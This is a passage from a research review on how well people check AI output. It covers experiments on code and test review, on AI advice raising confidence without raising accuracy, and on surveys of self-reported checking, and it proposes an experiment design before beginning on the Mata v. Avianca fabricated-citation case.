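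Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". On the connection task, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol and 42% of the missing certificate checks. It gave relevant advice in nearly half of the remaining cases. On the Gmail task, it warned about badly stored passwords and keys but did not mention several other flaws found in every solution.

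Such a review is therefore useful when it finds a problem, but the reliability of a clean result depends on the task, and developers can't easily tell which kind of task they have. Copilot ran on GPT-4o in this experiment. Current models are much better at finding security flaws, so they would probably miss fewer.

### Reviewing tests and code that AI wrote

Many programmers now let AI write the tests as well as the code. The closest match to the experiments on checking answers is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, all written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked whether each one was correct and how confident they were.

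The errors can be subtle. In one of the paper's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The AI's assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, when it should only have skipped comparing an entry with itself. For a list containing 2 twice, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion raises an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would pass.

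The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions correctly, a false alarm rate of 26%, but detected only 49% of incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Half of all the assertions were correct, compared with about 59% of those the programmers accepted. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, so it didn't indicate which judgements to recheck.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The comments did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments made people less accurate than good comments did, and raised their confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Chatbot explanations have a similar effect on people answering factual questions, but these readers could have checked the comment against the code in front of them.

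The experiment recorded confidence only once per assertion, so it doesn't show that reviewing made anyone surer. The functions were short exercises, and the models that wrote the assertions are old. AI-written tests are also not necessarily worse than human-written ones. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) compared the two using four methods and found them about equally good.

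An AI that writes tests by looking at faulty code may take the mistake for the intended behaviour. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) found, however, that most of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed after the bug was fixed. These tests missed the bug because they used inputs on which both versions behave the same, like the tests with Ana.

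Another experiment tested how developers review code when they start from an AI's review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. For a third of the reviews, the developers had no earlier review to start from, and for another third they had one by GPT-4. For the rest, they had a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had disguised as an AI review.

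Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both when they worked alone and when they started from GPT-4's review. With the complete list, they usually reported all of them. Their confidence in their reviews was about the same in all three conditions. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from one added few others because they concentrated on the places it pointed to.

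The AI review therefore didn't inflate confidence, but confidence was a poor indicator of how many problems reviewers had caught. Those who reported every problem were about as confident as those who missed half. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Most of the planted problems concerned style, structure or documentation, so the results may not apply to security.

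Labelling code as AI-written makes reviewers look at it for longer. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label increased the time they spent looking at a passage by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read it more thoroughly. The code contained planted faults, but the study deliberately did not score whether the extra time helped reviewers find them.

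AI agents now write entire pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and people decide whether to accept them. No known experiment on such changes measures both reviewers' confidence and the share of defects they catch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy on these changes. Most of the available evidence comes from records of real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), for example, found that changes by Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those by two other agents, Devin and Codex, typically received one or two. Such records show how many reviews a change received, but not how many of the defects the reviewers found or how sure they were when they approved the code.

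## Experiments in which AI supplies the answer or helps with the judgement

Some programmers in Perry's experiment trusted the AI's code before testing it. An AI's answer can raise confidence without any separate check, so researchers have to measure the effect of checking against that baseline. If people are 76% sure of a wrong answer after reading it and 80% sure after searching the web, the search added only 4 percentage points. Several experiments measure the baseline by giving people an AI's answer, or the option of asking for one, without telling them to check it.

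### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In each of five experiments, some people had access to an AI and others did not, and everyone could answer "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. In the first experiment, participants could put the questions to the model itself. In the others, they saw answers that the researchers had recorded during the first. (One of the 18 recorded answers, that a cartoon turtle was green, was acceptable.)

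Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. In one experiment, they fell from 44% of responses to 3%. In the other four experiments, among people not paid for accuracy, they fell from 17–36% to 1–6%. Across the unpaid groups, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%.

Only one experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. It paid half of the participants for accuracy.

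| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Mean confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Reports of these results often combine figures from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* pairs the rise in confidence from 30% to 76% with the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but among the people who rated their confidence, "I don't know" answers started at 17%, not 44%. According to the abstract, confidence "nearly doubled", which matches the result for paid participants. Among unpaid participants, confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI.

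Without AI, people's confidence was close to their accuracy. Even if they rated every "I don't know" at zero, their confidence in their other answers would have averaged only about 36, and a third of those answers were right. With AI, confidence averaged 76 and only one answer in ten was right. If the ratings are read as probabilities, overconfidence rose from about 2 points to 66.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots right about three-quarters of the time could reasonably be 75% sure of a chatbot's answer about a film. The newer models the researchers tried often answered five of the six questions correctly, so the questions are an extreme case, and the 66 points are weak evidence of overconfidence in everyday use. The results do show that people gave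 up right answers of their own, since those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right.

### Paying people to be right

The paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know", so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Saying "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing, but on average the paid group with AI stood to lose about 38 cents, compared with 7 cents for the paid group without AI.

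Payment helped a little. It reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised the accuracy of people with AI from 10% to 17%. It made no significant difference to their confidence. In two later experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payment rule at every question. People with AI then answered "I don't know" 7–8% of the time, up from 1–2%, but people without AI still did so about 40% of the time.

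### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

People have little to reason from when they answer film trivia. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used puzzles that people can solve by reasoning but that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but people can rule that out with a few seconds of arithmetic, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

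In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

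People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to AI got 71.0% right when it was giving right answers and 31.5% when it was giving wrong ones, or about 51% overall. At the end, everyone rated their confidence in their answers as a whole, and the average was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without. Confidence was therefore 11.7 points higher with AI, while accuracy was about 5 points higher. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by about 6 points, from 20 to 26.

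A single rating can't show how sure people were of the answers that the AI got wrong. But people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI should have been less confident overall, because each additional wrong answer cut their expected score by nearly 6 percentage points. Each one lowered their confidence by only about 1 point, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the data make a drop of more than 3 points unlikely.

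In another of their experiments, 450 people online rated their confidence after every puzzle. Average confidence was 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% on a single puzzle without it. Confidence was about the same whether the AI was giving right or wrong answers, although people's accuracy was 74% when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. The ratings still tracked accuracy somewhat, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being right. These averages include puzzles on which people never consulted the AI, so they show the effect of having it available, not of reading its answer.

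Some participants in this experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they became better at telling good advice from bad. The feedback probably helped by showing them how often the AI was wrong, but the experiment introduced the rewards and feedback together, so their effects can't be separated.

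Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Across their three experiments, they classify as surrender 73% of the cases in which people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer. But they infer this from the answers people gave, without observing how people reached them. Someone who checked the AI's arithmetic and missed the mistake would also count as having surrendered. The 73% therefore measures how often people accepted wrong answers, and it includes an unknown number of failed checks.

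### Estimating one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. People typically thought they had got about 17 right, but *The ChatGPT confidence gap* puts the true figure closer to 13, which was still better than the score of people who worked alone. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates, which gave people a reason to be honest about their doubts. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most people rarely sent the chatbot more than one message per question, which suggests that few tested its answers by questioning it.

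Four problems in 20 is a gap of 20 percentage points, but people also overrate themselves on hard reasoning tests when they work without AI. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory, people who worked alone were overconfident by almost exactly the same amount. We therefore can't tell from the size of the gap how much AI contributed to it.

On tests like this, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI, and that people who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. A second experiment, with 452 people, gave similar results.

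AI does not always have this effect. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated its score, by 0.9 questions without AI and 0.5 with ordinary AI help. The AI group was slightly more confident relative to its results, as in the other experiments, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Nor did the groups differ significantly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

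### Trusting the AI and trusting oneself

People who are surer of an answer may trust the AI more, or may feel more capable themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured these two kinds of confidence separately. They asked 300 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. A randomly chosen 146 saw a GPT-4 plan for the second and third events, and the others worked alone throughout. Before and after each event, everyone rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information.

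Seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers write in the abstract that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for that is weak. After planning, the two groups did not differ overall in self-confidence (p = 0.999). The researchers base their claim on an interaction that was only just significant (p = 0.042). Among people who saw advice, self-confidence afterwards depended less on self-confidence beforehand. Compared with similar people without advice, those who started out unsure of themselves ended up slightly surer, and those who started out sure ended up slightly less sure. These shifts cancel out, so there was no general boost. The advice also made no difference to how confident people felt about planning the fourth event, which everyone did without help.

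An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows why random assignment matters. They let 200 people choose whether to see the AI's advice, and those who declined it gained more self-confidence than those who asked for it. People who turn down help differ from those who want it, and may also feel proud of having managed alone, so this result doesn't establish that AI advice holds self-confidence down.

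In the 300-person experiment, the researchers secretly removed three important steps from each of the AI's plans. People who saw these plans included 18% of the removed steps in their own plans, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. But their plans were more complete overall, with 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44%.

### How an average hides lost corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar trade-off in a much larger set of 35,613 judgements, made by 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions, while others asked, for example, whether an AI's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

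One kind of help showed people three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to split the task into smaller questions. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit those and answer the rest.

Joint answers were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. On these figures, AI help made little difference. The table divides the items by whether the model got them right when working alone. The accuracy figures for items the model got right were derived from the other figures Shi and colleagues report.

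| Items | Share of all items | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 35% | 37% | 21% |
| **All, with Sonnet's suggestions** | **100%** | **62.5%** | **61.7%** |
| Gemini right | 63% | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini wrong | 37% | 36% | 22% |
| **All, with Gemini's subtasks** | **100%** | **62.5%** | **64.5%** |

With Sonnet's suggestions, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items that Sonnet had got right and fell by 16.1 points on those it had got wrong. The fall was more than twice as large but applied to about half as many items, so the two nearly cancelled out:

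0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8

If an organisation already has the AI's answers, reviewers help only by correcting the wrong ones. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, that share fell to about 7%, although their overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

Showing several possible answers did not solve the problem. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion chose the right one on a set of questions about deception, and 16% on a set about which of two replies a person had preferred. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Perhaps Sonnet gave more convincing reasons for the answer it ranked first.

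People who used Gemini's subtasks also reported higher confidence. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that adjusts the person's and the AI's confidence ratings for past accuracy, then picks the answer with the higher rating. The rule chose people's answers more often when they had used the subtasks, but the answers it picked were 0.5 points less accurate than with unassisted people, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, a system that uses reviewers' confidence to decide when to overrule an AI could become less accurate if AI help makes reviewers more confident while they catch fewer errors.

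Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected the judgements for each condition in separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. They also sorted the items by the model's answer when it worked alone, which was not always the advice that people saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. However, the pattern was the same with both kinds of help, which is what one would expect if people adopted the AI's answers more often. In the event-planning experiment, which did assign people at random, AI help also made people more likely to miss what the AI had missed.

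### How much of the rise could come from checking

The Perry, Marcoccia, Shaw and Colombatto teams all randomised access to AI but not whether people checked its output, so their results can't show what checking would have added.

Their baseline is not entirely free of checking either. Participants could work through a puzzle again or try to remember a scene from a film, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, which rules out web searches if people complied, but not mental arithmetic. Some of the rise in confidence may therefore come from checks that people chose to make.

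Access to AI can also raise confidence much more than checking its answer does. It raised confidence by 46 points on the unpaid film questions, while doing research raised confidence in wrong answers by an estimated 9 points in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but researchers who compared people without AI to people who had AI and checked it could easily mistake confidence that came from the answer for an effect of the check. Recchia and colleagues avoided this by asking participants to rate their confidence after they saw the AI's answer and before they searched.

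The baseline varies too much between tasks for researchers to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. It was 46 points on the film questions, 12 on the laboratory puzzles and about 5 when people rated each puzzle separately. The baseline also limits how much a check can raise confidence, since someone who is already 76% sure can gain only 24 points.

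## Surveys and what people say about their own checking

People do most of their checking at work or at home, where no researcher is watching, so surveys and interviews are the main evidence on how often they do it. They are weaker evidence for claim (c), that people overrate their ability to check, because few of them measure how many errors people catch. Hümmer and colleagues tried to address this by having people solve problems as well as answer questions.

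### Proving an answer and getting it right

The study ran in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 students and staff. Each wave included the same four problems: finding 20% of 150, deciding whether a triangle has a right angle, working out a probability for two draws, and choosing the most profitable production plan for two products. For each problem, people said whether they had asked ChatGPT, whether they thought the solution was correct, and whether they could prove it.

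The table shows the results for the production problem, which was the hardest.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the solution was correct | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Said they could prove it | 66.7% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Gave the right answer | 50.0% (10 of 20) | 46.7% (7 of 15) | 47.8% (11 of 23) |

In the third wave, 80.0% felt able to prove the solution correct, but only 47.8% had it right. Hümmer and colleagues suggest people overestimated their ability to verify.

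The reasoning is sound if both percentages describe the same people and the same solutions. Nobody can prove a wrong answer right, so at least 32% of the group would have been mistaken about their proof. But it is unclear whose answers the 80.0% describes. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) state in an earlier paper on the third wave alone, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, that the figures for belief and proof cover only people who asked ChatGPT, while accuracy covers everyone who tried the problem. Their numbers don't fit that description. On the easiest problem, 90.9% said they could prove the solution, but only one of 22 people had asked ChatGPT, and a percentage of one person can only be 0 or 100.

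The 80.0% also can't be a share of the 22 people listed for the production problem, since 80% of 22 is 17.6. There were at most 23 participants, so the figure must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10, 12 of 15 or 16 of 20. Eleven people solved the problem. If 16 people claimed a proof, at least five were wrong. If 12 did, at least one was wrong, and if eight or four did, they may all have been right.

The two figures may concern different solutions. The researchers scored the answers people submitted, but someone who had just used ChatGPT may have been thinking of its solution when they answered the question about proof. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for accuracy alone runs from about 27% to 69%.

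The earlier paper's abstract reports a much larger gap between belief and accuracy from the same data. Its figure of 80.8 points is based on only 13.0% of people solving the production problem. But the paper lists 11 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which is 47.8% correct and gives a gap of 46 points. The later paper mostly uses 47.8%, but repeats the 13.0% in one table.

The wrong answers suggest how someone could sincerely believe they had a proof. In the problem, a factory could make up to 100 units, with at most 20 more units of product B than of product A. Each unit of A earned 50 and each unit of B earned 30. The best plan was to make 100 units of A, for a profit of 5,000, but many people chose 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. Anyone who checks that plan against the limits and adds up the profit will find no mistake, because the plan is allowed and does earn 4,600. They will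 see the error only if they compare it with a more profitable plan. Nobody recorded how participants checked, so this may not be what happened.

People's answers also depended on how general the question was. In the third wave, 59.1% said they could check solutions to complex problems in general, while 80.0% said they could prove this one. The general figure had been 65.0% in the first wave and 72.7% in the second. Over the same period, the share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, so these figures don't show people becoming more confident in their checking as they used AI more. But some participants joined or left between waves, and the samples are too small to establish a trend.

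The study is therefore weak evidence for claim (c). Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not independently assess how well participants could verify AI solutions. They suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong solutions and see whether they spot the errors.

### How often people say they check

In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, three-quarters of people said they checked at least sometimes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 users of AI chatbots, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always checked, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

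Other surveys suggest much less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and one by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. These results need not conflict, because someone who checks only important answers can truthfully say both that they check and that they have relied on AI without checking.

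The same person may also give inconsistent answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people leaned towards agreeing that they often double-check a chatbot's responses, with an average of 3.41 where 3 is neutral. But their average answers were close to neutral on whether they assume responses are accurate until proven otherwise (3.10) and whether they skip fact-checking unless something seems obviously false (3.12). These averages don't show a firm habit of checking.

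"Checking" also covers activities that differ greatly in how many errors they can expose. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) sorts students' descriptions of how they check. Some rework the problem themselves, some read through the AI's steps looking for mistakes, and some look only when an answer seems off. A student who reworks the problem could catch a convincingly explained error that a student who waits for an answer to look odd would probably miss. If a questionnaire only asks how often students check, all three groups could give the same answer.

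In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on spotting AI errors mentioned verification. Of those, 70% described using another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, and 30% described going back to the same model, for instance by asking how confident it was or by repeating the question, which can't expose a mistake the model makes every time.

Many people in Ryser's survey decided whether to check based on how much a mistake would matter, which is sensible. Others waited for a sign of trouble. One wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct."

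### Confidence and critical thinking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 real examples of tasks from 319 people who use AI at work. For each task, people reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort it took, and how confident they were in themselves and in the AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

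The survey didn't measure whether the work contained errors, so it can't distinguish careless trust from justified trust. Trust in AI may make people careless, or people may think less about tasks that AI handles well, in which case their confidence and lack of scrutiny would both be reasonable.

For each task, all of these measures also came from the same person's account. Someone who sees themselves as capable may remember being careful, whether or not they were. The researchers first gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code. The examples helped participants understand the questions, but they may also have prompted some to count a quick glance as verification.

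Lee and colleagues give a good reason to ask people anyway, which is that some judgements leave no trace in the work. Someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have read it closely and decided that it needed no changes, but the document would look the same if they had never read it. Self-reports can capture this kind of judgement, though they can't show how good it was.

### What people report and what they do

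Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who said they always checked AI output also described accepting its summaries uncritically. They recommend comparing survey answers with chat logs.

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualisation to make and interpret charts with ChatGPT, and analysed the logs of all 60 sessions. Participants reported moderate to high confidence, averaging 3.73 out of 5, but the researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data. These mostly involved asking ChatGPT which calculation it had used.

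In 26 of the 60 sessions, at least one chart was hard or impossible to use, or the participant wrote down a factually wrong conclusion. Two people made almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had used yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. Neither person was among the three who tried to verify the data.

However, participants didn't greatly exaggerate their checking. On average, they rated their intention to verify at 2.93 out of 5, which the researchers describe as low and consistent with the logs. The count of three may also be too small, because someone who looked for mistakes in a chart without typing a question would leave no record of it in the conversation. Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on uncertainty scores recorded both the sources people said they used and the links they clicked,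 which allows a closer comparison.

There is more evidence on how well people judge their use of AI than on how well they report their checking. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people, using simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of the tasks. Another group, who did the tasks with a chatbot available, used it on 47%. For the easiest tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

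This suggests that people may underestimate how much they use AI, but it doesn't show that they misremember it, because the two groups were different people and stating a preference in advance is different from reporting past use. People may also use a chatbot that is already on the screen when they would not have opened one themselves.

Yu and colleagues found a larger error in judgements of time. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and on the easiest tasks it made people slower. Using AI did not correct the mistake. Compared with people who had worked alone, those who had just completed two tasks with AI were more inclined to think it was faster, and they chose it more often for the next tasks (44.5% against 27.7%).

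Professionals can make a similar mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be faster. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the data on the same 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the times are averaged. Newer tools may well save time, but the result shows that people can wrongly feel helped by AI even when the effect is as easy to measure as time. AI's influence on a person's answer is harder to observe, so there is at least as much reason to doubt self-reports about it.

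Researchers can't correct self-reports by adding a fixed amount. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated their number of visits. People may similarly overstate how often they check AI answers while understating how much they use AI, or the reverse.

### When a check changes how dependent people feel

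Questionnaires about reliance usually ask people to judge their own dependence. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), for example, participants wrote two pieces with AI available, then described each by choosing one of five options, from "I wrote it entirely myself" to "AI wrote almost all of it". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) measures software engineers' reliance on AI with a questionnaire, and most of the answer scales run from "never" to "very often".

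Checking could lead people to understate in surveys how much they rely on AI. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question, spends five minutes searching the web, finds nothing that contradicts the answer and accepts it. Because they read several pages and made a decision, the conclusion may feel like their own, and they may report depending on AI only "a little". But if those pages couldn't have exposed a mistake, the AI determined their answer just as much as if they had never searched.

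The figures in this example are invented. Two groups each receive five wrong answers from an AI. One group decides straight away, while the other first reads web pages that don't settle the questions. Afterwards, everyone rates two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Invented example | No check | Web check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, on average | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
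| "I depended on the AI" | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| "I considered the answers carefully" | 3.6 | 5.7 |

People accepted just as many wrong answers with the web check as without it, even though their questionnaire responses suggested that it made them more careful and much less dependent on the AI. A company that used such a questionnaire to test a "check before you use" rule would conclude that the rule worked, while the same number of errors got through.

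Everyone in the example may have answered honestly. The people who checked did put in more effort, so their higher rating for care may be accurate. But "depended on the AI" can mean two things. It can mean that they took the AI's word without looking further, and in that sense they did depend on it less. It can also mean that they would have answered differently without the AI. To measure that, researchers need a third group who answer the questions without it. If that group gave the same wrong answers to one question in five, the AI caused three wrong answers in five in both of the other groups, whatever people said about their dependence.

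This distortion could also make the results of ordinary surveys misleading. If checking makes people feel less dependent without changing what they accept, those who check more will report less reliance, and checking will seem to protect them. Checking could also make people feel more dependent. Someone who searches the web and finds only what the chatbot already told them may realise how little they have added.

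A direct test would randomly assign people to check AI output or not, then compare their self-reported reliance with the number of wrong answers they accept. None of the studies described above did this. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues used only self-reports, Yu and colleagues studied the decision to use AI, and everyone in the visualisation study could choose whether to check. The distortion is therefore plausible but has not been established.

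Other evidence makes it more plausible that people can misjudge their reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures that reliance from how people work. In interviews, some programmers who relied heavily on AI and recalled the finished system poorly said they hadn't known the code included certain features. People can't accurately report how much they depend on features they don't know about. But this finding came from very few interviews, and it concerns what people had noticed in the code, not the effect of checking it.

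### A design that would separate the effects

One experiment could test for the distortion and all three claims about checking by measuring behaviour, confidence and self-reported reliance in the same people. Participants would see, say, 20 AI answers, 14 of them right and six wrong. They would rate how likely each answer is to be right, then spend five minutes on it in one of three ways, chosen at random for each person. Afterwards, they would rate it again and decide whether to accept it.

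| Group | What people do between the ratings | What can change their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Think about the answer, without any sources | Time, further thought and rating twice |
| Check that can't reveal the error | Read pages on the topic that never give the fact in question | All of these, plus the experience of checking |
| Check that can reveal the error | Read similar pages, one of which gives the fact | All of these, plus relevant evidence |

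The difference in confidence between the no-check group and the group with uninformative pages would show how much confidence comes from the experience of checking. A careful reader should be able to see that these pages lack the fact. Otherwise, people could reasonably become more confident because they had good grounds to expect the search to work. The difference between the groups with uninformative and informative pages would show what the evidence adds. The researchers would calculate both differences separately for right and wrong answers.

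The researchers would test claim (b), that AI help raises confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, by adding a group who answer the same questions without AI. For claim (c), they would ask everyone at the end how many of the six wrong answers they thought they had caught, and compare that with the number they had actually rejected. Participants would also fill in a questionnaire about their dependence on the AI before learning their results. If the group with uninformative pages reported less dependence than the no-check group but accepted as many wrong answers, that would be direct evidence of the distortion.

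Another group could search the web freely, to show what people do when nobody chooses their sources. The researchers would log this group's searches, the pages they opened and the time they spent on each answer. This logging could follow *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), whose tool for checking data-driven articles records the order in which people use different checking methods and how long they spend on each claim. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking clicks on sources alongside confidence. The logs would show whether someone opened the page containing the answer, but not whether they understood it.

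The experiment would need many more people than the 23 in the third wave of Hümmer's study. Suppose each person's average change in confidence on wrong answers is measured, and these averages have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups.

Asking questions can also change how people behave. Some participants in Ryser's survey lost trust in AI after seeing an example of an invented answer in it. Rating confidence before a check could also make people warier, so some participants should give only the final rating. What people believe about the AI's error rate matters too. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which let no wrong figures through when given the true error rate. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked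 seven fewer of the nine figures in each document, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of documents. People may not react as strongly, but every group should get the same information about how often the AI is wrong.

The hardest part of designing an experiment on checking is choosing the errors. If researchers plant them by changing a number or a name in a correct answer, the rest of the text may still fit the original and reveal the mistake. When an AI makes its own mistake, it often builds a consistent explanation around it. Planted errors may therefore be easier to catch than natural ones, which would make checking look better than it is. Researchers can also make checking look worse than it is by planting errors so subtle that hardly anyone would find them.

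A better experiment would include both kinds and report their detection rates separately. But researchers can use a natural error only if someone has already found it, which favours errors that can be found. Lijo proposes a blind audit of finished work, in which independent reviewers look for remaining defects without knowing how the work was produced. Auditors could do the same for answers that people had checked in their own jobs, where no errors were planted. They would still miss some errors, and because audits take expert time, each would probably have to cover a random sample of the work.

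## Court cases in which a check missed invented citations

Court filings get something close to a blind audit, because the opposing lawyers and the judge have reason to look up the decisions cited. They can easily show that a decision is invented, since published decisions have fixed places in numbered volumes. The judge can then make the lawyer explain under oath what they did to check. In the cases below, the lawyers had made some kind of check or thought their software had.

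### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. On 1 March 2023, a colleague filed Schwartz's brief, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

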